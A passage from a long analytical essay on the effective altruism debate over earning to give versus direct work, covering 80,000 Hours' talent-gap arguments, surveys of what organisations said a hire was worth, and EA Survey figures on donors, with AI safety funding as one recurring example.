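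Hurford doubted that outside money was arriving as fast as people assumed. He had tried three times to raise funds for a project, and each time the person he asked was surprised that nobody had already funded it. He also thought that well-paid jobs taught useful skills early in a career, and that earning to give suited more people because they could do it without changing jobs or moving to another city.

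MacAskill responded that his poll had deliberately set these last two considerations aside. He suspected that his colleagues would have answered more than 15 per cent if he had asked what share of the whole movement should earn to give, allowing for people's temperaments. Hurford admitted he had known they would be talking past each other somewhat. They may also have meant different things by earning to give. Hurford's lowest donation figure came from people who earned at least $60,000 and gave at least 10 per cent, while a commenter guessed that 80,000 Hours meant something more like $100,000 and 50 per cent.

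### Todd's case for talent gaps

Todd made the fullest case for direct work on 27 November 2015, in 80,000 Hours' article on talent gaps. He called effective altruism's focus on funding gaps one of the movement's more serious mistakes. He thought this focus arose because the movement began with people asking how best to spend money, which led them to look for, and find, problems that money could solve.

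Hurford used the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity recommended by GiveWell, as an example. GiveWell advises donors, so it looks for charities that can use a lot of money and need few extra staff. Todd pointed out that someone who started from GiveWell itself, or from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would conclude that most people should do direct work. Todd's examples show that Hurford's was unrepresentative, but they were no more representative themselves. Nobody had counted the useful openings for money and for people across all the causes, which would have been necessary to settle the matter.

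Todd offered some evidence from people in charge of the work. 80,000 Hours had asked four biomedical professors how much yearly funding would be worth as much to them as one outstanding researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two named sums in the millions. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had described the situation as "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor" in 2013, the same year MacAskill wrote in Quartz that charities had workers but lacked money. But four professors in another field and one charity head are a small sample, and people who run research groups have reason to value good researchers without considering what a donor could achieve elsewhere.

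The expected balance between funding and direct workers mattered more than the balance in 2015, because a student who began training that year would not be ready for several years. Todd expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold in the next couple of years as their careers advanced. He also expected Open Philanthropy's giving to grow. He put it at several tens of millions of dollars a year at the time, but the organisation might eventually give away $8 billion. A 5 per cent return on that sum is $400 million a year, and spending the sum itself over 40 years would add $200 million a year. He could think of nothing that would increase the supply of capable direct workers as quickly, since people take years to train and funders take time to trust them.

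The money came more slowly than Todd expected. In August 2016, a commenter on the EA Forum added up the grants listed on Open Philanthropy's website and got about $40 million, or roughly $13 million a year over three years. But Todd was right that funding would grow. Coefficient Giving expected to commit a billion dollars to AI safety and related work in 2026, more than he had predicted for all its causes together.

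He accepted that money has some advantages. Anyone can help fill a funding gap, but only people with the right skills can help fill a talent gap. Donors can also give a fraction of their income, while few people can spend 30 per cent of their working time on research. He therefore thought that the movement had been right to begin with money and should now move on.

### Money and people in AI safety

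Todd gave one paragraph of evidence on AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had recently raised large academic grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. He knew of other funders, including billionaires, who would pay for safety researchers but did not think there were enough good ones. He argued that higher salaries would not help much because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested in the research.

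He added that some funders worried instead that nobody could make progress on the problem at all. They were waiting for someone to prove otherwise, and earlier demonstrations of progress had brought large increases in funding. A researcher who could show progress would therefore attract money as well as do useful work.

The grants of 2015 partly support this account. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach organisation that works on catastrophic risks. In the first half of the year the institute invited research proposals, planning to spend about $6 million of his gift on them, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015). Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 in August. The institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each (Future of Life Institute, 2015).

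Todd wrote that Open Philanthropy had given as much as it thought necessary to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. If so, a small donor adding to this round in September would have been paying for proposals that experts had judged weaker. But Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute general support* says the grant was meant to increase the number of high-quality proposals the institute could fund. The round therefore had more good proposals than Musk's money could pay for, until a second large donor increased the budget by a fifth.

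The round also shows that funding could attract some researchers quickly. Within months of the call, 37 teams had won grants for AI safety research. Presumably most of them already had the technical training, and the money gave them a reason to apply it to AI safety. Todd's point about slow training applies more to people who would devote their whole careers to the most speculative risks.

MIRI, by contrast, relied more on individual donors. Hurford noted that MIRI claimed in its fundraiser that it could use as much as $5.5 million, more than four times Open Philanthropy's August grant. In the discussion under Hurford's post, someone who recruited for MIRI rejected the distinction between funding and talent constraints. The recruiter asked whether an institute is short of talent or of money if it offers a world-class researcher $50,000 a year and nobody takes the job. By 2015 MIRI paid more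 than that, but still much less than industry.

The recruiter also wrote that with more money, MIRI could have run seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, set up posts for visiting professors, and hired researchers to spend much of their time recruiting others. It could do these things only if it knew the money would last long enough to pay the people it attracted. The recruiter conceded that MIRI was then finding it harder to recruit excellent mathematicians who liked its approach than to raise money, but added that more money would have made recruitment "much, much easier".

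That is the best evidence from 2015 about an AI safety employer, and it is mixed. It supports Todd's view that a gifted mathematician interested in MIRI's research would probably have done more good by joining MIRI than by donating what an ordinary programmer could. But it counts against his claim that money could do little about the shortage. The recruiter had an interest in saying that money would help, since MIRI was asking for donations, but the plans were specific and plausible.

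The evidence for the wider claims of 2015 was thin. The 15 per cent figure came from four colleagues, and a commenter later complained that they had shown no analysis behind it. Todd's billionaires were anonymous, so readers could not ask them how many researchers they would fund or on what terms. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking for himself, also pointed out in 2016 that people hear about projects that get money but seldom about those that fail to. He proposed asking people to list the projects they had tried and failed to fund. Such a list would have shown what an extra donor could have paid for, which a survey of existing employers cannot show.

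Large donors continued to enter the field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch a centre at Berkeley led by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, its biggest grant in the field until then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The grant was almost as large as what the Future of Life Institute had planned to spend on its first round. It went to an established professor who could recruit others, which fits Todd's view that few people could lead new work.

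### MacAskill's second thoughts

A year after the poll, MacAskill worried that the movement was shifting too far towards direct work. In *Should you switch away from earning to give?* (2016), he said that 15 per cent still seemed about right, but that it should be made up of the right people. He thought people in quantitative trading, and those well advanced in earning to give, should wait a year or two before switching.

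He argued from comparative advantage, which he explained with two invented people. Jane can donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers. Joe can donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane is better at both, but she gives up eight papers to donate $100,000, while Joe would give up only six to donate the same amount. If only one of them earns to give, it should normally be Joe.

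Comparative advantage determines who should switch to direct work first, and the value of the work determines how many people should switch. Jane should do research if a paper is worth more than $12,500 in donations, and Joe should if it is worth more than about $16,700. Above the higher figure, both should do research, even though Joe has the comparative advantage in earning. One commenter found MacAskill's test (am I in the top 15 per cent for comparative advantage at earning to give?) impossible to apply because a person would need to know how good everyone else was at both earning and direct work.

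He made an exception for AI safety in his advice to traders. He thought that someone concerned about AI who could work on safety at an AI company should plausibly choose that over even a very good job in trading. He gave no estimate to support this judgement about the value of safety work.

MacAskill cited two findings that suggested the movement might be overcorrecting. Only 10 per cent of attendees at EA Global, the movement's main conference, planned to earn to give in the long term. Labenz (2016), in *Review of EA Global 2016*, counted just over 1,000 attendees, so 10 per cent would be about a hundred people. In an informal survey, organisations also said they were only slightly more constrained by people than by money.

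The 10 per cent figure probably understates how many people were earning to give, because traders and programmers may find it harder to take time off for a conference. A commenter from the trading firm Jane Street recalled that three people from its London office had attended the previous year's event in Oxford, and was fairly sure that none of them had come in 2016. In a 2015 survey of the movement, 512 of 2,352 respondents said they planned to earn to give, which was 36 per cent of those who answered the question. The conference figure is below the share MacAskill recommended, while the survey figure is more than twice that share.

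"Slightly" may also understate what the organisations said. MacAskill's informal survey appears to be the one behind 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), which covered 16 organisations in August 2016. They rated themselves on a scale from 1 (predominantly talent-constrained) to 5 (funding-constrained), with 3 as neutral. The average was 2.1, nearly halfway from neutral to the talent end, or 1.6 when weighted by the size of the organisation. Even so, their managers spent more of their time on fundraising (12 per cent on average) than on hiring (9 per cent). 80,000 Hours suggested that the organisations might see no suitable candidates to pursue, or might be putting too little effort into hiring.

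Only four of the 16 organizations worked mainly on AI or other catastrophic risks: MIRI, AI Impacts, and the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. The published averages combine their answers with those of animal charities and fundraising groups, so they are weak evidence about AI safety. It was also unclear whether the survey's figures for the monetary value of recent hires were yearly. 80,000 Hours replaced the survey with a larger one in 2017.

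Some organisations were still short of money. One commenter on MacAskill's post said he would mostly earn to give, on a roughly average German programmer's salary, because the Effective Altruism Foundation was so short of funds, although direct work suited him better. MacAskill said he would not be very surprised if the movement returned to stressing a shortage of funding within a few years. He disclosed that he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which depended in significant part on individual donors, including people earning to give, so he had an interest in keeping some of them in their jobs. He also thought it was risky for the movement to rely on one large funder.

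### Advice to people drawn to AI risk, 2015 to 2018

MacAskill's argument in 2013 had made earning to give the usual choice for a graduate with high earning power, whatever the cause. After 2015, someone worried about AI first had to ask whether she could do one of the jobs organisations struggled to fill. Todd listed AI risk researchers, and managers and operations staff for AI safety institutes. He also wanted more people with policy expertise, and suggested doctorates, think tanks and the civil service as ways to gain knowledge the movement lacked. Most of these routes take years of preparation, so following this advice meant giving up donations now for work that might be valuable later.

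Todd still recommended earning to give to some people. He thought it most promising for those who were an excellent fit for a very lucrative career, such as trading or founding a technology company, and for those already doing it successfully. He also recommended it to people so unsure which cause mattered most that they wanted to save their money and decide later. A trader already convinced that AI was the greatest problem had reason to keep earning because of their fit for the job, but not because of uncertainty about causes. 80,000 Hours kept publishing reviews of earning-to-give careers, including one of UK commercial law in early 2018.

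By 2018 the advice was more specific about AI. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* now included AI companies among the employers it covered, with one respondent each from MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. Leaders in the survey said the movement most needed government and policy experts, operations experience, technical machine learning skills, and good managers. A careers page from August 2018, which agent18 quotes in *Is EA bottlenecked*, prioritized research, policy and non-profit jobs over earning to give and listed AI safety among the top problems.

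Critics accepted the advice on AI more readily than the general slogan. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a forum post from May 2018, argued that each cause has its own gaps and that earning to give was a very good choice for someone focused on poverty. The post disagreed with Todd about other causes but agreed that AI safety was short of people.

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours said that confusion about "talent gaps" had grown since it began promoting the idea in 2015, and accepted part of the blame. It now advised naming the specific skills a field lacks. This mattered most to people who had read the 2015 message as a reason to leave a well-paid job. A software engineer who gave $30,000 a year might have resigned because AI safety needed talent, then found that it needed research mathematicians and experienced managers. Under the revised advice, she would have found out which posts were hard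 to fill, and whether she could fill one, before she stopped donating.

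## What organisations said a hire was worth, 2017 to 2019

While 80,000 Hours was steering people towards direct work, it also tried to measure how much employers valued their staff. In August 2017 it surveyed people at a meeting of the movement's leaders in Oakland and emailed organisations that had not attended. Thirty-eight people replied, most of them senior staff from 17 organisations, and six declined. 80,000 Hours repeated the survey in June 2018, and 37 people replied, about two-thirds of those asked. Its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) gives the results for both years side by side.

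In 2017, the leaders were asked how much money they would need that day to make up for a typical recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for three more years. In 2018, they were asked how much they would need if the hire stopped working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years. Leaders gave separate figures for a junior hire, such as a research assistant or events organiser, and a senior hire, such as a director of research or a chief executive.

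| | Junior, 2017 | Junior, 2018 | Senior, 2017 | Senior, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering | 23 | 26 | 24 | 27 |
| 10th percentile | $30,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 | $380,000 |
| Median | $250,000 | $450,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Mean | $1,300,000 | $1,050,000 | $8,200,000 | $7,400,000 |
| 90th percentile | $1,000,000 | $3,210,000 | $19,000,000 | $20,000,000 |

These sums cover three years. Divided by three for comparison with yearly donations, the 2018 medians are $150,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one, and the 2017 medians are about $83,000 and $333,000. The hypothetical programmer who could donate an extra $78,000 a year would nearly match the junior figure for 2017 and reach about half of the one for 2018. Hardly anyone could donate $1 million a year, so if the senior figures are even roughly right, people who can do senior jobs should almost always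 do them. Earning to give compares much more favourably with junior jobs.

The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very large answers. The mean for a junior hire in 2017 is above the 90th percentile. For a senior hire, 80,000 Hours originally published a 2017 mean of $7.6 million. Leaving out one answer lowers it to $3.6 million, so that answer must have been about $100 million. 80,000 Hours concluded that the answer was not a mistake. In 2018, nine of the 27 people who priced a senior hire wanted at least $10 million.

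From the 2017 survey to the 2018 survey, the median for a senior hire tripled and the median for a junior hire rose by 80 per cent. 80,000 Hours nevertheless described the two years' answers as very similar and said this gave it more confidence in the 2017 results. The 2018 survey is not much of an independent check, because many of the same organisations took part both times and, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged, reading the first results might have influenced people's second answers.

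The leaders' answers to another question in 2017 suggest a milder shortage. 80,000 Hours asked how much more good their organisations would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice the pool of applicants, adjusted for quality. The median answers were 28 per cent for funding and 40 per cent for applicants. If twice the applicants meant twice the staff, the exponents in the Cobb–Douglas formula would be about 0.36 for money and 0.49 for people. An extra worker would be worth about 1.4 times the money spent per person. For an organisation spending $150,000 per person, that is roughly $200,000 a year before subtracting the worker's salary.

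80,000 Hours also asked staff at animal welfare and global poverty charities its question about losing a hire in 2018. Only six people answered. Their medians were $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, less than a tenth of the main survey's figures. Yet staff at these charities rated their shortages of funding and talent at 2.6 and 3.6 out of 5, almost the same as the main group's ratings, which convert to 2.5 and 3.8 on that scale. This is weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that the dollar figures depend heavily on how much money an organisation expects to have.

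### AI organisations and AI jobs

Eight of the 37 people in the 2018 survey worked for groups concerned with AI or other catastrophic risks. Most respondents wanted to stay anonymous, and 80,000 Hours did not publish separate hire values for these groups. The headline figures combine these eight people's answers with those of charity evaluators, movement builders and others.

A commenter on *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, a forum discussion of the 2017 results, complained that the sample leaned towards work on the far future. This matters less to readers who already care about AI risk than to those comparing causes. But the survey was not limited to AI employers. In 2018, 80,000 Hours classed 10 respondents as working on the long-term future and 15 as working on movement building or research about effective altruism's priorities.

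The closest figures for AI work come from a separate question in 2018. Eighteen leaders estimated how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to bring into the community a person who could get a particular job.

| Job the person could get | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $1,430,000 | $3,950,000 |
| AI-related post as a senior security official in the US government | $2,500,000 | $11,830,000 |
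| Technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $2,500,000 | $3,290,000 |

(80,000 Hours left the label off the government row when it published the table, but the order of the questions identifies it.)

These prices are for a whole career. Spread evenly over 30 years, $2.5 million is about $83,000 a year, which some programmers could donate. However, the leaders also placed a very high value on getting people soon. 80,000 Hours asked them to imagine getting two people as good as a recent hire instead of one, but some years later, and to choose the delay at which they would be indifferent. The median answer was two years. If r is the yearly discount rate, then:

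(1 + r)² = 2

which makes r about 41 per cent. At that rate, nearly two-thirds of the value of a career comes from its first three years, and $2.5 million for the career corresponds to about $730,000 for each year of work. Hardly any programmer could donate that much.

The discount rate is therefore crucial, but probably too high. Some leaders told 80,000 Hours that they had given little weight to the second person because their organisation did not need two people with the same skills, but 80,000 Hours had meant that person to be free to work elsewhere. Taken literally, the 41 per cent rate would also count against long training, because a researcher arriving in five years would be worth less than a fifth as much as one arriving today. 80,000 Hours strongly advised against making substantial career changes based on these answers.

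It was also unclear what the money would otherwise have paid for. Some leaders may have imagined Open Philanthropy cutting that year's spending on AI safety, and others may have imagined it giving slightly less to global health thirty years later. A leader who placed less value on the alternative would name a higher price for the same researcher.

### Why the answers may mislead

The survey questions were hypothetical, and no respondent had to give up an employee or a donation. In notes published in May 2019, 80,000 Hours said that most people seemed to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. It said they could easily picture losing a colleague, but not all the ways they would adapt or the useful things they could do with several million dollars. It concluded that mistakes had probably raised the figures.

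The leaders also had reasons to give high answers, since a high figure makes an organisation's work look important and may attract applicants. 80,000 Hours raised the possibility that leaders were promoting their organisations, but pointed out that high figures could also put off donors by suggesting that their money achieves little. It also thought leaders might undervalue junior staff, because some later become managers or do good work elsewhere. These biases may not cancel out, and nobody has measured them.

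80,000 Hours defended the general size of the figures with the example of GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. Someone who improved its recommendations by 3 per cent would add the equivalent of $3 million a year. This shows that a hire can be worth millions, but the calculation depends on GiveWell directing a known sum of money, and an AI safety institute has no comparable measure of what its research achieves.

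The most serious problem with using these figures for career decisions is that the leaders were valuing people they had already recruited and trained. A new applicant still has to go through selection and training, may not work out, and takes up managers' time throughout. 80,000 Hours explained this in an October 2018 follow-up on the EA Forum, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*. In the comments, the staff member who wrote the survey question said its framing was probably a mistake.

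The same discussion included a dispute over how much to subtract for managers' time. Todd imagined an organisation that spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million worth of good. A new hire who adds $1 million is valuable but raises the total by only 10 per cent, so managers may have more important things to do than recruit. A commenter with recruiting experience replied that an applicant should then subtract whatever the managers would otherwise have achieved. If they could have produced $950,000 of good in the same time, hiring her adds only $50,000, and she would do more good by donating more than that, which takes none of their time.

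Todd agreed that the cost of recruiting should be subtracted from the published figures. He guessed that recruiting took a month of senior staff time, worth about five months of a junior employee's time, which would reduce the value of a three-year junior hire by 5/36, or 14 per cent. He thought most leaders had tried to allow for the time spent managing a hire afterwards. The commenter doubted this, with some support from the May 2019 notes, in which 80,000 Hours conceded that leaders could easily have forgotten managers' time altogether. If they had, the reduction should be much larger than 14 per cent.

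80,000 Hours also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers an organisation's leader a choice. The genie will either create a job applicant who is as far ahead of the next-best candidate as the organisation's last hire seemed before they were hired, or give a sum of money to any people or organisations the leader chooses. The sum at which the leader is indifferent between the two is close to the donation-equivalent.

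### A year of failed applications

In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous applicant reported applying for 20 posts in 12 months without getting an offer. The posts involved improving the long-term future, building the movement, or supporting work such as grantmaking. Some readers had taken the talk of talent gaps to mean that capable people would find jobs. The applicant had understood that the long-term future badly needed people but did not need more money, so earning to give was "kind of off the table". In hindsight, the applicant would probably have chosen posts more carefully and looked for other ways to do good sooner, or at least applied with lower expectations.

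The post had 277 karma, the forum's measure of votes, when agent18 wrote *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*. That was the highest score of any post on the forum. The votes suggest that many readers sympathised with the complaint, but they don't show how many had the same experience.

An applicant with the usual success rate of 1 to 10 per cent could plausibly be rejected 20 times in a row. If each application independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the probability of 20 rejections is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance it is 36 per cent, and with a 1 per cent chance 82 per cent. Real applications are not independent, because several employers may reject someone for the same reason, which makes a long run of rejections more likely.

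There were also very few jobs. 80,000 Hours estimated in May 2019 that the 20 or so effective altruism organisations together had 20 to 40 openings a year, fewer than a single large consulting firm has. By that estimate, the applicant had tried for at least half as many jobs as opened in a year.

Open Philanthropy had more money than any other employer in the movement, but it too found selection difficult. In 2018 it recruited generalist research analysts through a long application process followed by a trial period. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote its report on the recruitment, said that in most cases the organisation could not tell which candidates would suit the job until about two months into the in-person trial. Senior staff could therefore spend months on someone whose application looked strong before they knew whether to keep her.

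Rejected applicants also lose time and confidence. A commenter on the October 2018 post imagined a 23-year-old management consultant who leaves a promising career because she thinks effective altruism organisations need people like her, then becomes a "perennial applicant". Another commenter worried that frustrated applicants would drift away from the movement, leaving fewer good candidates in later years. One person who had been rejected several times disagreed, saying they had learned something from most of their applications and that getting far in a process had increased their motivation.

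### How a field can be short of talent and reject most applicants

A small organisation can badly need good people and still be able to take only a few. Suppose one with 20 staff can train four newcomers a year without neglecting its work. If 15 of its 100 applicants would do the job well, it has to turn away 11 good candidates. Doubling its budget would not immediately give its managers time to train more people. 80,000 Hours added that one bad hire can undo the work of several good ones, so managers have reason to leave a post empty when they are unsure about a candidate.

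The best candidate may also be much better than the second best. 80,000 Hours illustrated this with the heights of 100 people drawn from a normal distribution. The gap between the tallest and second tallest is about the same as the gap between the 36th and 50th tallest. An employer choosing one person from a hundred may therefore value that person highly and see little value in hiring the next few. If abilities are more unequal than heights, the gap at the top is even larger.

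In 80,000 Hours' November 2018 clarification, Todd made a related point about the word "talent". The rarer the combination of skills a job needs, the worse the shortage and the smaller the share of people who can fill it. In AI, he thought the field lacked four kinds of people:

- machine learning researchers who understood AI safety, especially those who could open up new lines of research
- operations staff able to run a non-profit with fewer than 50 people, or an academic institute
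- strategy and policy researchers who could bring order to poorly defined questions
- people with the policy expertise and experience to work in influential government posts

These descriptions might not fit a clever graduate, or many of the programmers who were well placed to earn to give. In the 2018 survey, leaders named up to six skills that their own organisation needed and up to six that the movement needed. Across both lists, operations received 41 mentions, machine learning or AI expertise 30, and software development and web development six each.

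The list of scarce skills also changed quickly. Operations received only 23 mentions in 2017, and 80,000 Hours then promoted it as one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks. When the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders again around July 2019, 33 of the 56 people they contacted replied, and operations fell to sixth place. The drop may mean people had responded to the advice, although the survey also included some different leaders. Someone who began retraining for operations in 2018 would have been preparing for a shortage that employers soon considered less urgent.

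The organisers published no new estimates of what a hire was worth in 2019. When leaders described what else held their organisations back, they most often mentioned a lack of capacity to manage and train newcomers.

### A shortage of people to judge people and projects

In its May 2019 notes, 80,000 Hours also inferred from the cost of hiring that if a recent hire is valuable mainly because she has already passed selection, organisations may be short of capacity to vet people, even when plenty of applicants could do the work. One leader had said something similar in 2017, describing the bottleneck as "coming to trust and train people" rather than a lack of people who could eventually do the job.

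The same reasoning applies to grants. Someone has to judge whether an unfamiliar group deserves money, and a funder with too few people to do this may fund only the groups it already knows. A commenter on the October 2018 post thought that many small projects had capable people but no money, while the core organisations had more money than they needed. In 2017, the leaders most eager to receive donations early were those whose new projects could run out of cash.

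In its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to suggest funds that might do more good than the movement's existing ones. One proposed a fund with a sensible manager who had more time than Nick Beckstead, who had been running both the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund. This leader thought $600 given to such a fund would do as much good as $1,000 given to the EA Community Fund. On that estimate, a manager with more time would make each dollar do two-thirds more good.

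This was one person's guess, but if it was even partly right, asking whether AI risk work needed more money or more people was too crude. A donor who could find and judge neglected projects herself might achieve much more than one who gave the same sum to a well-known institute. A new employee who could assess grants or train others might be worth far more than one who needed close supervision.

### What changed in the advice

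80,000 Hours stopped presenting the dollar figures as a guide to career choice. In May 2019 it said they were most relevant to recent hires thinking of quitting to donate to their employer. It said that for people choosing between working at an organisation and earning to give to it, high figures were a reason to consider donating to a project with less money. It suggested that job seekers look instead at how much good the organisation does, how well the job suits them, and what they would learn.

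The November 2018 article still put direct work first for people who could fill one of the specific shortages, but it advised them to test this with little effort, by talking to people in the field or applying for a job, and to keep a backup plan. For people whose skills did not match what the top problems needed, it recommended earning to give or building useful skills as a high-impact option.

80,000 Hours also encouraged people to look for jobs outside effective altruism organisations. It pointed out that government, universities and companies could employ far more people, and it regarded work at effective altruism organisations as only one of ten priority paths. Someone interested in AI policy, for example, might start at a think tank, because the experience would be useful elsewhere if no job at a specialist organisation came up.

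This advice was more realistic, but harder to follow for people who saw jobs at effective altruism organisations as the mark of success. One commenter on the October 2018 post feared that many would regard a government job as a failure. Another pointed out that recommendations changed often, and that people lost status when the path they had chosen went out of favour. That gave them little reason to commit to the next recommendation for the years it might take to become useful.

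## How many effective altruists earn to give

Two estimates from 2014 of how many effective altruists earned to give differ widely. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?* estimated that at least 100 people were doing it, or 5 to 10 per cent of active effective altruists. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, surveyed 813 self-described effective altruists that May and found 214 earning to give, or 34 per cent of those who named a career.

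The two counts used different definitions. 80,000 Hours counted people who were involved in the movement, aimed for a high-earning career, aimed to give away more than 10 per cent of their income, and paid attention to how effective their gifts were. The survey let people choose a label for their career plans, and students who had never had a job could choose earning to give.

That survey was the first edition of the EA Survey. Volunteers started it, and the non-profits Rethink Charity and Rethink Priorities later took it over. The table covers seven of the eight editions up to 2024.

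| Survey | Subject of the question | Respondents | Earning to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Career aimed for | 628 answered | 34% |
| 2015 | Career plan | about 1,400 answered | 36% |
| 2017 | Career plan | unclear | 405 people |
| 2019 | Planned paths (any number) | 1,877 answered | 38% |
| 2020 | Current career (any number) | 2,166 in the survey | about 15% |
| 2022 | Main strategy for impact | at least 3,245 in the survey | 10% |
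| 2024 | Main strategy for impact | 2,078 in the survey | 15% |

The only years close to comparable are 2014 with 2015, and 2022 with 2024. *EA Survey 2017 Series* (Thomas, 2017) describes a survey of 1,019 individuals, but 1,160 people answered its question about gender. The 405 people were therefore 35 to 40 per cent of respondents, depending on which number is the right denominator.

The 2019 question was also about plans, but Rethink Charity let people tick as many paths as they liked. Of the 709 who ticked earning to give, 219 also planned to work at an effective altruism organisation, and only 283, or 15 per cent of everyone who answered, had no other plan. If people had been able to tick only one path, between 15 and 38 per cent would have chosen earning to give, so the share could have fallen steeply or risen slightly since 2015.

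In 2020 the question was about current careers, so students who planned to earn to give no longer had a reason to choose that option. The share earning to give was higher among non-students, at over 23 per cent. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* says the new wording probably exaggerated the drop from 2019, but still finds a fairly consistent decline among non-students from 2017 onwards.

Respondents to the 2022 and 2024 surveys reported their main strategy for having an impact through their careers, which is closer to a self-description than to a job or a plan. Tremlett (2025), in *Debate*, used the 15 per cent from 2024 as an estimate of how many effective altruists earn to give, but thought the figure probably included some people who had pledged a tenth of their income without trying to earn as much as they could.

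### Who earns to give

In 2024, 17 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women named earning to give as their main strategy. The gap by engagement with the movement was larger, with 21 per cent of less engaged respondents choosing it, compared with 10 per cent of highly engaged ones. Among EA Global attendees, 10 per cent had also planned to earn to give in the long term, which is unsurprising because the conference attracts committed people.

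Part of the gap arises because the survey's engagement scale gives working at an effective altruism organisation as an example of being highly engaged, so direct workers score highly almost by definition. A trader who gives away half her income may rate herself as less engaged because she rarely meets other effective altruists.

The gap also means that the overall figure depends on how many respondents were highly engaged. An average of 15 per cent implies that about 55 per cent were. The survey team suspects that less engaged people are less likely to take part. If highly engaged people were only a quarter of the movement, the share earning to give would be about 18.5 per cent.

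Many people earning to give are programmers. In the 2019 survey, 42 per cent of those planning to earn to give had a background in software engineering, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. People earning to give had lower incomes than press stories about Wall Street suggest. In one edition of the survey, non-students earning to give had a median income of $70,000 and a median donation of $3,000, and only 37 per cent earned more than $100,000.

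Many of those planning to earn to give also seemed open to other careers. When the 2019 survey asked how they would like to become more involved, 69 per cent said by giving more, and 57 per cent said by pursuing a career in one of the movement's causes.

The 2024 results break career strategy down by gender, race and engagement but not by preferred cause, so the share of people earning to give among those who put AI risk first has to be inferred. In 2019, people who had worked at effective altruism organisations gave AI risk a higher priority than other respondents did. Since highly engaged people are less likely to earn to give, the share among those who put AI risk first is probably below average. But in 2014, respondents who came to the survey through LessWrong were the best paid of the main groups and the most likely to support work on existential risks, so many of them could have afforded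 to earn to give.

Respondents to the 2020 survey reported giving $418,403 to long-term and AI charities in 2019, compared with $1.7 million to global poverty charities. The AI figure is incomplete because only a fifth of respondents gave any information about where they donated, and the category covered only MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, according to the code in Rethink Priorities' *Donation*, a technical version of the results. About 80 people reported gifts to these two, and their combined total was less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to Stuart Russell's centre.

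### What they gave

People who report earning to give vary widely in how much they donate. In the 2020 survey, their median donation in the previous year was $2,000, or 4.6 per cent of income. Thirteen per cent had given nothing and 38 per cent had given less than $1,000, while 21 per cent had given $20,000 or more. Only about 30 per cent had given at least a tenth of their income.

If 15 per cent of respondents were earning to give and 30 per cent of those gave a tenth or more, then about 4.5 per cent of all respondents did both. That roughly matches the bottom of 80,000 Hours' range for 2014, although 80,000 Hours counted people who aimed to give a tenth, while the survey counted people who had done so. The share of people who said they were earning to give and also gave substantially may have changed much less than the headline percentages.

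Some people counted as earning to give had not started giving. The blog post *ea donations* (2016) reports that the 316 people in the 2015 survey who planned to earn to give donated a total of $2.7 million in 2014. A quarter of them were students. Among the other 236, the median donation was $783, less than the median for non-students overall.

The median gift was $131 among those who thought it better to invest now and act later, and $1,933 among those who thought it better to act now. Saving therefore explains part of the low median, but a commenter pointed out that even $1,933 is only about 2 per cent of a $100,000 salary. The survey's rapid growth also lowered the figures, because more than a third of the 2015 respondents had become involved only that year and their gifts for 2014 came before they joined. In the discussion of the results, the volunteer group behind the survey, .impact,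 put the median at $1,500 for everyone who had joined by 2013, compared with $330 overall.

In 2020, too, people who had been in the movement longer gave much more. Those earning to give who had joined between 2009 and 2014 donated a median of around $20,000, or about 20 per cent of income. They were older and further along in their careers, so newcomers might reach the same level in time. But people who had joined early and then lost interest had probably stopped answering the survey.

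In 2014, Hurford and colleagues tried a stricter count and reported 106 people who said they were earning to give, had incomes of at least $60,000 and gave at least 10 per cent. Together they gave about $1 million. But elsewhere Hurford and colleagues counted only 84 people with incomes above $10,000 who gave 10 per cent or more, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The error may have affected the 2015 debate, because $1 million divided among 106 people is close to the $9,500 that Hurford used as his low estimate of a donor's yearly gift. If fewer people gave that money, his estimate was too low.

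### A handful of donors

Among respondents as a whole, a few very large gifts raised the mean far above the median.

| Year of gifts | Total reported | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $5.2 million | $450 | $8,906 | 23% | One donor gave $2 million |
| 2018 | $16.1 million | $684 | $9,370 | 24% | Top 1.3% gave 57% |
| 2019 | $10.7 million | $528 | $7,516 | 24% | Top 1.3% gave 60% |

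The column for gifts of 10 per cent or more excludes people with incomes of $10,000 or less. For 2018 (using figures from Rethink Priorities) and 2019, it also excludes students and anyone not working full-time. The exclusions therefore differ between years, but the proportion of earners giving at least a tenth hardly changed in six years. That proportion includes direct workers who keep a giving pledge, so it measures generosity rather than career choice.

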